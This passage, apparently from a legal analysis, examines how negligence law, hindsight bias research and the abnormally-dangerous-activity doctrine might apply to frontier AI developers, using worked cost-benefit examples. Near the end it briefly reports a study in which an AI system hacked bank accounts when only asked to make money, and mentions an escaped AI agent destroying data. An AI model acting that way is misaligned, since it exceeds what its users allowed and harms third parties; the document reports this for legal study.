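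Other courts have reached the same view. In *VIA Metropolitan Transit v. Curtis Meck* (2020), Chief Justice Hecht of Texas urged his own court to follow New York, Arizona, Indiana, Michigan and the District of Columbia. He reasoned that a brain surgeon has to do much more than a clinician treating scrapes, but both owe reasonable care under the circumstances. He also worried that a jury told to demand the highest care would find against the carrier almost every time, because nearly any accident can be prevented. The older rule survives elsewhere, including in California, where the state Judicial Council's *CACI No. 902. Duty of Common Carrier* (2025) has judges tell juries that carriers must use "the highest care". *No Longer the Highest Degree of Confusion* recounts how the plaintiff in the Arizona case argued, without success, that most jurisdictions still had the older rule.

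Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, doubts that AI developers should owe this "utmost care". If nobody can say what reasonable care means for a language model, requiring more than reasonable care does not help, and a jury might end up making the developer pay for every accident. He is more attracted to the rule for doctors, who generally meet their duty if they follow a practice that some recognised part of the profession accepts. That rule would suit a young field in which experts disagree about methods, but it would also tie the developer's duty to the practices of a few competing companies. If all of them skipped a test to save time, the care required would stay low however dangerous their models became, though Choi expects that courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices.

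The New York approach avoids this problem. Without any new standard, a jury can demand more care from the developer of a model that can disable a power grid than from the developer of a spelling checker.

### Pricing three levels of safety

Ramakrishnan is interested in what happens when a developer could not pay for a disaster, but his figures can also be used to work out how much more care a higher estimate of risk requires. He imagines a developer whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme would cost $10 million and cut the chance to 1%. An advanced one would cost $50 million and cut it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one would cost $200 million and cut it to 0.1%.

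Each programme should be compared with the next cheaper one. Moving from basic to advanced costs an extra $40 million and lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which is worth $1 billion. Moving from advanced to comprehensive costs an extra $150 million and lowers the risk by an amount worth $800 million. A developer facing a 2% risk must therefore buy the comprehensive programme.

Suppose experts disagree about the 2% starting risk but agree about the share of the risk that each step removes. The first step removes half, the second a quarter and the third a fifth. If the starting risk is r, the first step prevents an expected loss of r/2 × $200 billion, which equals the step's $10 million cost when r is 0.01%. Below that level, the developer need not take even the first step. The last column of the table gives the break-even point for each step.

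| Step | Extra cost | Expected loss prevented if the starting risk is 2% | Starting risk at which the step just pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to basic | $10 million | $2 billion | 0.01% |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | $1 billion | 0.08% |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | $800 million | 0.375% |

Two experts who put the starting risk at 0.5% and 20% disagree by a factor of forty, yet both would require the comprehensive programme. Experts at 0.1% and 0.3% would both require the advanced one. But experts at 0.35% and 0.4%, who nearly agree about the danger, would disagree about whether the developer had to spend another $150 million. A trial judge could avoid much argument by working out the break-even points before hearing witnesses on the probability.

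Lawyers could still get different answers from the same estimate by choosing what to compare. At a starting risk of 0.2%, the comprehensive programme costs $200 million and prevents an expected loss of $380 million, so a plaintiff could argue that the developer should have bought it. But the final $150 million of spending prevents only $80 million of that loss, so the advanced programme was enough. The developer's lawyers would have to show the jury the costs and benefits of each step separately.

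The table also depends on the experts agreeing about how well safeguards work, and often they will not. Some people are very worried about AI because they think the available safeguards are poor. Suppose a pessimist puts the starting risk at 20% but believes the final step would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points. That reduction is worth $100 million, less than the step costs. A sceptic who puts the starting risk at 0.5% and thinks the step removes a fifth of it would value the step at $200 million. Only the sceptic would then require the extra spending, though the pessimist would presumably want the developer to withhold the model.

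So the care required rises with the danger, but there is no reason for it to rise in proportion, even though the California legislature's reference to proportional care might suggest that. In one of Weil's examples, each additional dollar of care does less than the one before, so an injury about twenty times as large calls for only ten times as much spending, and the remaining risk to other people is more than eight times as large. In the example of the three safety programmes, a developer facing a 20% risk buys the same safeguards as one facing a 2% risk, because there are no others to buy. The only precaution left is to delay the model or not release it.

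### Delay as a precaution

The money a developer loses by delaying counts as part of the burden. In another version of Pandya's railway example, the railway makes a profit of $350,000 a year from enthusiasts who want to ride behind a coal engine. Electrification now costs only $35,000, but it would cut that profit by 60%, so its real cost is $245,000. Similarly, a developer that waits three months loses three months of sales.

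People outside the company lose something too. Perry (2023), in *Harmful Precautions*, finds that courts have nearly always ignored such losses. In his example, a bus driver could slow from fifty to thirty miles an hour, which would cost him $50 and spare pedestrians an expected loss of $500. Under the usual reading of the formula, he is negligent if he doesn't. But his passengers are doctors on their way to a hospital, and the delay would cost their patients about $480. The full cost of slowing down is therefore about $530, more than the $500 it saves. Perry argues that courts should count these effects on other people whenever they are reasonably foreseeable. A few judges have already moved in this direction. In 1999 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who did much to popularise Hand's formula, remarked that a precaution against one kind of accident can make another kind more likely,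 and that this is a cost of the precaution.

Suppose the developer of the model that can attack a power grid could spend three more months testing it. The delay would cost the company $60 million in profit, and the tests would lower the chance of a $10 billion blackout by one percentage point, which is worth $100 million. If only the company's costs count, it was negligent to release the model without the tests. But suppose electric utilities would have used the model during those three months to find and repair weaknesses in the grid, and that the public would have gained $70 million as a result. The delay would then cost $130 million in total, more than the tests are worth, and the developer was right not to wait.

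Smaller decisions have the same structure. Ramakrishnan describes a developer choosing how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Refusing to answer might stop a few people from harming themselves but would leave many others without useful information. He argues that a negligence analysis can include the effect on those others, and that judges can dismiss whole classes of claims when liability would burden the community too heavily.

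The benefits lost by delaying a release are as hard to estimate as the risk, and the company that knows most about them has a reason to exaggerate. A court should be wary of a developer that tells investors its model will transform medicine and tells the jury that people would have died with each month of delay, but has measured neither effect. The benefits of an early release may also be brief. In an April 2026 interview that Ramakrishnan cites, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said that other companies would soon match his company's hacking model and that openly available Chinese models would do so within eighteen months. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, the public loses little when a developer holds its own back, but it also gains little because attackers can use the rival's.

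A belief that AI will have an enormous impact therefore does not, by itself, show that a developer should have waited. If the blackout, the public benefits and the company's profits in the example were all ten times larger, the delay would still cost more than the expected loss it prevented ($1.3 billion against $1 billion). The belief has a much clearer effect on precautions whose cost does not grow with the power of the model. A $5 million security review still costs about $5 million when the model could do ten times as much damage, so each dollar spent on it prevents ten times as much expected loss.

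### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The formula works tolerably well for a $10 billion blackout. It behaves very differently when the possible loss is the death of everyone.

If each life counts as $10 million, a little below the figures American regulators have used in recent years, eight billion deaths are a loss of $80 quadrillion. A safeguard costing $100 million is then worth buying if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 800 million. An expert who thinks it lowers the chance by one in a million would value it at $80 billion, while an expert who thinks the reduction is one in ten billion would value it at $8 million, less than it costs, and let the company skip it. No experiment could show a jury which expert was right, because measuring such small changes in risk would require far more trials than anyone could run.

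Almost anyone who takes the danger at all seriously will put its probability above one in 800 million, so this reasoning would require the safeguards however much the experts disagree. It would also require the next $100 million of safeguards, and the next, until the company ran out of money or ideas. A defendant could use the same reasoning to argue against delay. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the model would help to prevent a pandemic that killed everyone, a delay that lost this chance would cost $80 billion, and the jury would have to subtract one invented number from another.

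The English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) suggests one solution. A woman standing outside her home was hit on the head by a ball from a nearby cricket ground. As Weil recounts, Lord Reid considered both how likely such an accident was and how serious it would be, and decided that the risk was too small for the club to be liable. He would not have excused the club merely because precautions were difficult. He said that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

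A court could likewise ignore any change in risk below some minimum, which would keep the most speculative figures out of the calculation. But the minimum would have to be arbitrary, and Lord Reid's own approach gives weight to the seriousness of the harm, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction may not be negligible even though the same chance of a bruise is.

The extinction risk from AI may be much larger than these numbers. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. The numbers are tiny because a court has to ask how much one company's missing safeguard changed that chance. A rule for every developer may change it much more, though a legislature considering such a rule would still have trouble measuring the change.

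The rules on proximate cause would also limit the problem in an ordinary lawsuit. Suppose a developer left out a safeguard that was worth paying for only because of a remote chance of extinction. People hurt in a local blackout would struggle to show that their injuries came from the danger that made the omission careless.

### Objections to the formula

Some critics agree that the law should weigh costs against risks but think Hand's formula does it badly. Weil argues that it gives companies the wrong incentives whenever courts make mistakes. He imagines a precaution that costs $900 and lowers the risk of a $100,000 injury by one percentage point. The company should take it, because the reduction in risk is worth $1,000. But a company that cares only about money will take it only if it expects to lose more than 90% of the lawsuits that follow when it doesn't, and juries are not that accurate.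 Large errors lead a company to take too little care, though small ones can lead it to take more than it should in order to stay well clear of liability.

This is a serious objection because juries will probably make large errors about AI, but its force depends on how close a precaution's costs and benefits are. In the example of the three safety programmes, with a starting risk of 2%, the developer has a reason to take the final step if it sees at least a 19% chance of being found liable without it. The figure is 4% for the middle step and 0.5% for the first. These percentages assume that the developer could pay for the damage. If the starting risk were 0.4%, the final step would cost $150 million to prevent $160 million of loss, and the developer would need to see about a 94% chance of being found liable. Jury error therefore distorts decisions most when costs and benefits are nearly equal,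 which is also when the choice matters least to society. Weil sees such errors as an argument for strict liability, which would not depend on the jury's judgment of care and would also discourage careful companies from doing too much of a risky activity. But he thinks that argument overlooks what victims could have done to avoid the danger. When a stranger is hurt and neither side was careless, he would instead divide the loss according to each side's share of responsibility for causing it.

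*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* objects to adding up small costs to many people and weighing the total against a grave injury to one. Suppose a company could spend $1,001 to remove a 10% chance of $10,000 in damage to the home of a town's only resident. The expected loss is $1,000, so the usual formula doesn't require the company to spend the money. But split among the company's 100 shareholders, the precaution would cost each about $10, which any of them would gladly pay to avoid such a risk to their own home.

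The article proposes comparing individuals first. The jury would compare the largest burden the precaution would place on any one person with the largest expected loss anyone would suffer without it. If one was much greater, that would count strongly for or against the defendant. If they were about equal, the jury would move on to the next pair. It would compare total burdens and losses only if no pair settled the matter.

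This would explain some famous verdicts. Ford left an $11 safety feature out of the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a crash. By Ford's figures, adding such a feature to all its vehicles would have cost $137 million and prevented $49.5 million of harm, yet a jury found the company negligent. On the article's reading, the relevant comparison is between an extra $11 for each buyer and some buyers burning to death. But Ford's figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the company prepared them for federal regulators who were considering fires in rollovers, while the Pinto in the lawsuit had been hit from behind. A case about cigarette lighters fits the theory better. The plaintiff argued that childproofing would cost the manufacturer $50 million, prevent at least $200 million of harm, and add only a few cents to what each buyer paid. The Illinois Supreme Court let her claim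 go to a jury.

For AI, the proposal would often demand more care. Suppose restricting the grid model to vetted customers cost $200 million, or $2 for each of 100 million users. Without the restriction, a man on a home ventilator might face a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in a blackout, an expected loss of $1,000 if his life is valued at $10 million. Because his loss would be larger than any single user's, the proposal would favour the restriction even if the totals favoured an open release. But some precautions endanger some people while protecting others. Another patient might die in a blackout that an engineer with access to the model would have prevented, and comparing the two patients would do little to settle whether to restrict it. The proposal could also lead to safeguards being approved one by one because each costs only a few dollars per person, until together they cost a great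 deal.

If the jury compares losses between individuals, a one-in-a-billion chance of everyone's death counts as an expected loss of one cent to each person. The jury would then favour leaving out a safeguard that would cost an employee or shareholder thousands of dollars. This prevents the $80 quadrillion total from deciding every case, but many people would think it a strange reason to discount a threat to all of humanity.

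The most common complaint about the formula is that courts don't really use it. Perry lists courts in more than two dozen states that have cited it or weighed the same three factors, but he notes that it does not appear in jury instructions. Pandya agrees that judges do not normally explain it to juries. In 1949 Hand himself warned that its factors were hard to estimate.

Weil replies that the formula makes explicit what juries do more roughly when they ask how a reasonable person would have behaved. Such a person would not spend more to protect herself than the harm she expected to avoid, and would not be much more cautious about risks to others than about risks to herself. Vague instructions may hide a jury's errors without reducing them. The formula also matters before a case reaches a jury, when a judge decides whether the evidence of carelessness is strong enough for a trial and when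 lawyers advise a company whether to settle.

In a trial over the blackout, though, the jurors would probably hear something like the New York instruction in *Boyd v Manhattan & Bronx Surface Tr. Operating Auth*, quoted by Smith (2007). Under that instruction, jurors decide what a reasonably prudent bus company would have done about the dangers it knew of or should have foreseen. If "AI developer" replaced "bus company", the twelve jurors would have to decide how much a prudent developer would have spent and whether it would have waited. They would learn the probabilities and prices only from the witnesses and the lawyers' closing speeches.

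## Guarding against hindsight and other errors in judging risk

Those jurors would also know that the blackout happened, which the developer did not know when it released its model. The law requires them to set this aside and judge the decision by what the developer could have known at the time. People are bad at this because once they know how something turned out, they overestimate how likely it was and how easily others could have seen it coming. Psychologists call this error hindsight bias and have studied it since the 1970s.

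### Judging a precaution after the accident

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight in a negligence case with 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each student heard a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 to watch the bridge through the winter, when no boats used it, and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cause $1 million in damage. One group heard a planning meeting held before any flood, while the others heard a trial held after the city had hired nobody, a loose barge had jammed under the bridge, and a bakery had flooded.

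Everyone heard in the recording that the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%, so they did not have to do the Hand formula's arithmetic themselves. Even so, 24% of the students in the planning meeting wanted to hire the operator, while 57% of those at the trial held the city liable for not hiring one. A judge who works out the break-even probability for the jury, as one might for the three safety programmes, therefore cannot rely on this to stop hindsight from affecting the verdict. The students' most common estimates included 5% and 15%, on either side of the threshold, so some students may have decided who should win and then chosen an estimate to match.

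In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (1999), Hastie, Schkade and Payne showed jury-eligible citizens a video about a railway with track that federal safety officials had declared hazardous. Some were told of no accident and decided whether the railway had to obey an order to stop running trains there. Others learned that a train had derailed and polluted a river, and decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages. Hastie and Viscusi give the citizens' figures in *What Juries Can't Do Well* and compare them with the answers of 95 state judges.

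| Who answered | Decided against the railway | Estimated chance of a serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, before the accident | 33% | 34% |
| Citizens, after the accident | 67% | 59% |
| Judges, before the accident | 15% | 20% |
| Judges, after the accident | 25% | 36% |

About two-thirds of the citizens wanted to punish the railway whether the derailment did $24 million of damage or $240,000. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million, nearly ten times the smaller loss. The citizens may have thought a worse accident could easily have happened, but judging by their verdicts, they don't seem to have weighed the cost of repairs against the damage.

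Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, objects that the two groups heard different facts. People deciding beforehand heard that most derailments do little harm and that a train often carried just one tank car of detergent. People deciding afterwards heard neither point, but learned that a spill had devastated a trout hatchery and that the railway had already lost on negligence. Lempert adds that among those asked to answer as jurors, the share against the railway rose only from 37% to 59%. He also points out that Exxon, which was facing $5 billion in punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, helped pay for the research, though he vouches for Hastie's integrity. In their reply, *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, Viscusi and Hastie (2002) call his account of their work "confusing and incorrect". The different facts probably explain part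 of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it, because Kamin and Rachlinski kept the testimony almost identical and found a gap of about the same size.

Lempert's more interesting objection is that an accident is evidence of how likely it was. When something supposedly very rare happens, a sensible person usually concludes that it was less rare than that. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, finds that courts have no consistent way of dealing with such evidence.

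The problem is worse when experts disagree. Suppose that before the blackout, some experts put the chance of an attack at one in 500 and others at one in 100,000, and a reasonable developer thought each group equally likely to be right. The average is about one in 1,000, so the expected loss from a $10 billion blackout was about $10 million, and a $15 million safeguard was not worth buying. But a blackout is 200 times likelier if the higher figure is right, so once it has happened, anyone reasoning correctly will be more than 99% sure of that figure. The expected loss is then about $20 million, and the safeguard seems worth buying. If the developer had given the worried experts only a 10% chance of being right, the blackout would raise the estimated risk about ninefold. Jurors who reasoned this way would estimate the risk correctly but wrongly blame the developer, which had no means of knowing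 which experts to believe.

### Companies that put a price on safety

A developer might hope to protect itself by recording, before release, why it left out a safeguard. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested how 489 jury-eligible citizens reacted to such a record in a hypothetical case. A car company had left out safer wiring that would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life saved, and people died. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had decided. Viscusi later tested two more accounts on another 206 people, and his *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) reports both sets of results.

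| How the company decided | Share who favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| It made no analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| It valued each life at $800,000, the compensation a court had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| It valued each life at $3 million, the regulator's own figure | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer made an analysis, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
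| It explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company was right to leave the wiring out if a life is valued at the regulator's figure, yet jurors made the largest awards when the company used that figure. Viscusi suspects that jurors thought their award had to exceed the company's value for a life. They may also have been punishing companies for knowing the risk, since those companies had counted the expected deaths and gone ahead, while the company that made no analysis thought the risk was insignificant.

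Real juries have reacted the same way. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned when a drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu from behind. The jurors had seen a 1973 memo in which an engineer valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs argued that moving the tank would have cost $8.59 a car. Viscusi redid the calculation with $7 million per life and found that preventing the fires was worth $77 a car, so the jury had good reason to think the design was wrong. But one juror objected to any use of statistics. A developer that compared the $200 million cost of vetting customers with the expected deaths of people on home ventilators could expect a similar reaction if jurors saw the comparison in its files, even if its calculations were right.

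### Very small probabilities

The break-even probability was 10% for the drawbridge and one in 2,000, or 0.05%, for the $5 million safeguard against the blackout. In the railway experiment, the lowest estimate from any citizen judging after the accident was 2%, and the lowest from any judge was 5%. Officials had declared that track hazardous, so high estimates had some basis. But if jurors in the blackout case gave estimates in a similar range, they would find the omission of almost any safeguard negligent, and it would hardly matter whether experts put the probability at one in 500 or one in 100,000.

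In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that nearly 500 potential jurors made particularly large errors when a large loss was very unlikely. Hastie and Viscusi review some likely reasons. People tend to overestimate a small risk once someone has pointed it out, and to ignore risks nobody has mentioned. A developer may therefore overlook a danger that jurors later find obvious. People will also pay a great deal to eliminate a risk. In one study, shoppers valued a cut in the risk of injury from household chemicals from 5 in 10,000 to zero more than a cut from 15 to 5, although the second cut was twice as large. Jurors who think this way would give a developer too little credit for reducing a risk it could not eliminate.

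Uncertainty about the probability of harm further distorts how people judge risk. Most people would rather face a definite risk of 2 in 1,000 than an even chance that the risk is either 1 or 3 in 1,000, though the average is the same. Hastie and Viscusi infer that juries will be harshest when the risk was most difficult to estimate, which is when a company was least likely to choose the right precautions.

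### Blame for harm done by an AI system

Jurors may also blame the AI itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans divided the blame for incidents such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and the deletion of a business's data. Just over a third put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then told participants that a system cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. In 73% of the cases where people had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. Much of this shift came from scaling up everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% the victim or user received more than a proportional increase. For example, one person first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the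 AI, then raised the victim's share to 25% and lowered the company's to 30%.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the user had only asked it to make money, participants blamed the AI more than the user (74 to 50 on a hundred-point scale). When the user had told it to hack the accounts, they blamed the user far more than the AI (87 to 47). They also judged the developer to be a strong cause, which lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI.

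A developer could be rated badly on such a scale and still receive a small share of the fault, because Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, while Nguyen and colleagues' participants had to assign shares that added up to 100. In the blackout case, jurors might put most of the blame on the attacker who gave the order. They would probably blame a developer more if its agent chose harmful methods itself. Everyone in both experiments knew that harm had occurred, so neither could test for hindsight bias, and the case for expecting it in AI trials rests on older research into decisions about bridges, railways and other matters.

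### What mock juries leave out

Kamin and Rachlinski's students answered alone, and so did the citizens in the railway case. Real jurors discuss the case with one another, which might correct some mistakes but can also make awards larger. *Punitive Damages*, a book by Sunstein and colleagues, reports this "severity shift" in experiments with more than 600 mock juries. The experiments concerned the size of awards, so they do not settle whether discussion makes jurors better at estimating a past risk.

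A real trial is also much longer than a fifteen-minute video, and the defence can spend days reconstructing what the company knew. Judges can correct a verdict afterwards, as the trial judge did when he cut General Motors' punitive damages to about $1.1 billion. Most suits settle, but Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that this removes the bias, since the lawyers and mediators who negotiate settlements also know how things turned out. Records of real verdicts are an imperfect check on the experiments because, as *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* explains, commercial verdict reporters include too many wins for plaintiffs.

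Lempert also questions whether harsh verdicts do any damage overall. Many people with good claims never sue, so companies don't pay for much of the harm they cause, and an excessive award in one case may partly make up for this. He admits that he is speculating. The argument has some force for AI, because victims may never learn that a model was involved, but this offsetting effect doesn't help a careful company that happens to lose.

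### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The simplest safeguard is to warn the jury. In one version of the drawbridge trial, the judge reminded the students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. The warning made almost no difference, with 56% holding the city liable after hearing it and 58% without it. But with only about 25 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of 20 percentage points. In other studies, people became less biased when they had to give reasons why things might have turned out differently. Kamin and Rachlinski therefore suggest verdict forms that require jurors to write down such reasons, which a court could easily try.

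Courts can also split a trial so that the jury decides whether the defendant was at fault before hearing how badly anyone was hurt. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021) describes experiments in which the severity of an injury influenced mock jurors' views of fault, and Kamin and Rachlinski cite research suggesting that split trials may reduce findings of liability. In the railway experiment, however, the amount of damage had no effect. A split trial hides only the details of the harm, so jurors still know that something went wrong. Two scholars of psychiatric malpractice have proposed hiding that too, but a court could not do so after an event as widely known as a regional blackout.

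Safety records made before an accident give jurors something other than hindsight to judge by. Lempert thinks people immersed in such evidence may see the decision as the company saw it, though nobody had tested this when he wrote. A developer could, for instance, ask outside forecasters for estimates before release and keep a record of their reasons. Viscusi's results suggest that it should also record the safeguards it adopted because of its analysis, since a company that could point to such improvements did better than one that had only a calculation.

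Viscusi would go further and stop plaintiffs from using a company's risk analysis as evidence if the analysis followed federal methods and used the government's value for a life. The company could still use the analysis in its defence. It would lose this protection if it left out a precaution that the analysis had supported. This might work for cars, where crash records limit what a company can plausibly assume. But an AI developer could use the official value for a life and still get the answer it wanted by assuming a low probability of disaster.

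Hindsight would matter less if jurors asked whether the developer had followed industry custom or complied with regulations, because both exist before the accident. Hastie and Viscusi mention relying on custom but point out that hindsight might distort that judgment too. Compliance probably has to be a complete defence to make much difference, since the company's use of the regulator's own figure did not sway Viscusi's mock jurors. He suggests such a defence for car makers whose analyses a federal agency has reviewed and approved. The safety plans and incident reports that California and New York require would be a weak basis for such a defence, because a company can produce them without any official deciding whether a particular safeguard was worth its cost.

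A judge can dismiss a case before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. The judges in the railway study were much less inclined than the citizens to punish the railway, and Hastie and Viscusi would give judges more of these decisions. But the judges' estimates of the danger also nearly doubled after the accident. They seem to have done better mainly because they applied the legal test for recklessness more strictly. None ruled against the railway unless they thought the repairs were worth at least 3.6 times their cost. These judges were about to attend a course in law and economics, so they may not have been typical. In *How Do Judges Think About Risk?*, Viscusi found that judges too make systematic errors about unlikely events with very large losses.

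A judge is also supposed to leave genuine disputes of fact to the jury. If one qualified expert testifies that the chance of a grid attack was one in 500 and another says one in 100,000, the judge will find it hard to hold that no reasonable jury could believe the higher estimate. The more the experts disagree, then, the harder it is for the developer to get the case dismissed early. Without a dismissal, the developer must either settle or let jurors who lived through the blackout decide how likely the attack had been.

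## Deciding whether frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity

A judge could take the question of carelessness away from those jurors by ruling that the developer was engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would then have to pay for the deaths and the burnt-out equipment even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. But the judge would first have to decide whether AI is dangerous enough for the rule to apply, relying on the same experts, who disagree with each other.

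### From a flooded mine to the Restatements

The rule comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a flooded coal mine. John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but failed to seal them properly, and in December 1860 the water burst through and flooded a nearby mine worked by Thomas Fletcher. Rylands had not been careless himself, and under the law of the time he was not liable for his contractors' mistakes, but he still lost. Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in at his peril. The House of Lords agreed in 1868, although Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

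English judges have since narrowed the rule. In 1946 the House of Lords refused to apply it to an explosion that injured an inspector inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from the site. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) describes the remaining rule as a branch of private nuisance, the law that protects people's use of their land, and the rule covers only isolated escapes. An English company that lost data to an escaped AI agent would probably recover nothing under it.

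American courts loosened the rule's connection with land and applied it to dangerous activities in general. The three Restatements define those activities differently.

| Restatement | The risk | Common usage | Value to the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1938), "ultrahazardous" | Serious harm that even the utmost care cannot rule out | Rules out strict liability | Not part of the test |
| Second (1977), "abnormally dangerous" | Three factors: a high degree of risk, the likelihood that any harm will be great, and the inability of reasonable care to eliminate the risk | One factor | One factor |
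| Third (2010), "abnormally dangerous" | A foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone uses reasonable care | Rules out strict liability | Not part of the test |

*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) lists the Second Restatement's six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, then applies them to AI. One is whether the activity suits its location. A judge weighs the factors together and need not find all six. Most state courts still use them.

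Whether a court follows the Second or the Third Restatement of Torts could decide a case about AI. Under the Second, a judge who expected AI to cure major diseases could count that against strict liability. Under the Third, the judge would not weigh the benefits, but strict liability would not apply once the activity had become common, however dangerous it was.

### One ruling for a whole activity

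Whether an activity is abnormally dangerous is a question of law for a judge. If the state's highest court upholds the classification, it applies to everyone in the state who does the same thing, whereas a jury's finding that one developer was careless binds only that developer. The classification also changes nothing until the danger crosses a threshold, and then the developer pays for all the harm the rule covers, so liability doesn't rise gradually with the danger.

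A risk can be "highly significant" because harm is likely or because the harm would be very severe. No Restatement sets a numerical threshold, so judges mostly compare the new activity with old ones such as blasting.

Judges also have to estimate the risk that remains after reasonable care, which can make experts' disagreements matter more than they do in a negligence case. In the earlier example, a model might do $200 billion of damage and its developer could choose among three safety programmes. Experts who put the starting risk at 0.5% and 20% agreed that the developer had to buy the comprehensive programme, so a jury deciding whether it was careless could ignore their dispute. A judge deciding whether the activity was abnormally dangerous would have to choose between them, because even after that programme removed 95% of the risk, the first expert would expect a remaining loss of $50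 million and the second would expect $2 billion.

A lower risk estimate can even strengthen the argument for strict liability. At a starting risk of 0.3%, the comprehensive programme isn't worth its price, so reasonable care requires only the advanced one, which removes three-quarters of the risk. The remaining expected loss is $150 million, three times what remains when the starting risk is 0.5%.

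Expert surveys are more relevant here than in a dispute over one company's precautions, because the judge is classifying a kind of activity. But the surveys so far have not covered how much risk would remain if every developer were careful. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study assumed nearly the opposite, that there would be no new safeguards.

### Risks that care can remove

The leading American case on this point began in January 1979, when the chemical company American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a railway tank car in Louisiana. Acrylonitrile is flammable and toxic, and manufacturers use it to make plastics and acrylic fibres. The car leaked in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs. According to Moran, the trial judge, between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons spilled and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes temporarily. The Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, which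 owned the yard, had to pump out and replace the ground water. Its documents listed the cost as $981,022.75, according to *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (Northern District of Illinois, 1987).

The railroad sued Cyanamid and won at first. Sykes recounts that Moran relied heavily on the six factors. According to ELR's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), he thought the chemical so dangerous that shipping it past homes created a great risk of serious harm even if a spill was unlikely. People who favour strict liability for AI often reason in the same way, from a small chance of an enormous loss.

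In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company*, Posner (1990) reversed that decision. The car leaked because the lid on its outlet was broken, probably because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it, and not because acrylonitrile corrodes valves. Negligence law already gives companies a reason to inspect their tank cars, and Posner saw no need for a stricter rule when ordinary care would have prevented the accident. In his view, strict liability is for activities that remain dangerous even when people are careful, so that the only way to have fewer accidents is to do the activity less often or somewhere else. Sending the chemical around cities would have been expensive and perhaps no safer, because American railway lines meet in cities.

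He also worried about how far the rule would reach. Acrylonitrile ranked 53rd on a list of 125 hazardous materials that railways carried in large volumes. The railroad's lawyer conceded that, under the trial judge's reasoning, strict liability would also apply to the 52 materials above it and quite possibly to the 72 below.

A judge who followed Posner would focus more on why the grid model's safeguards failed than on how much damage the model could do. If the developer never screened requests for help with attacks, the victims could win by proving negligence. They would need strict liability if the developer had used the best screening available and attackers had still gotten the model to help.

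A weakness of Posner's approach is that a court applying it fully would rarely impose strict liability, because investigators who look hard enough after an accident can almost always find somebody's mistake behind it. Such a court might even have decided *Rylands* the other way, because competent contractors would have sealed the shafts.

### How flying stopped being ultrahazardous

Posner explained the doctrine using *Guille v. Swan* (1822). A balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden, and a crowd ran in after him and trampled the crop. The court held him liable for all the damage, including what the crowd did. Nobody could steer a balloon, so even a careful balloonist could not have known where he would land.

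Lawmakers at first thought of aeroplanes in much the same way. In 1922 a national body that drafts model state laws proposed making aircraft owners liable for all damage on the ground, regardless of fault, and roughly twenty states adopted the proposal. The First Restatement in 1938 classed aviation "in its present stage of development" as ultrahazardous, because even the best aeroplane was not fully under its pilot's control. Then flying became safer and far more common. Most of those states repealed their laws, and courts generally switched to a negligence standard. The Second Restatement still recommended strict liability for ground damage in 1977, but in 1987 the Washington Supreme Court refused to follow it in a case about a plane that crashed on a Seattle homeowner's property.

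The drafters' reason for treating aviation as ultrahazardous fits today's AI rather well, since developers cannot fully control their models either. The drafters were also sensible to date their judgment. But the Washington decision came almost half a century after their comment, and Posner's ruling came nearly twelve years after the leak in Indiana Harbor. If a court classified AI on the evidence of 2026, later courts might apply its decision to models a decade newer. Those models could be much easier to control, as aeroplanes came to be, or much more dangerous.

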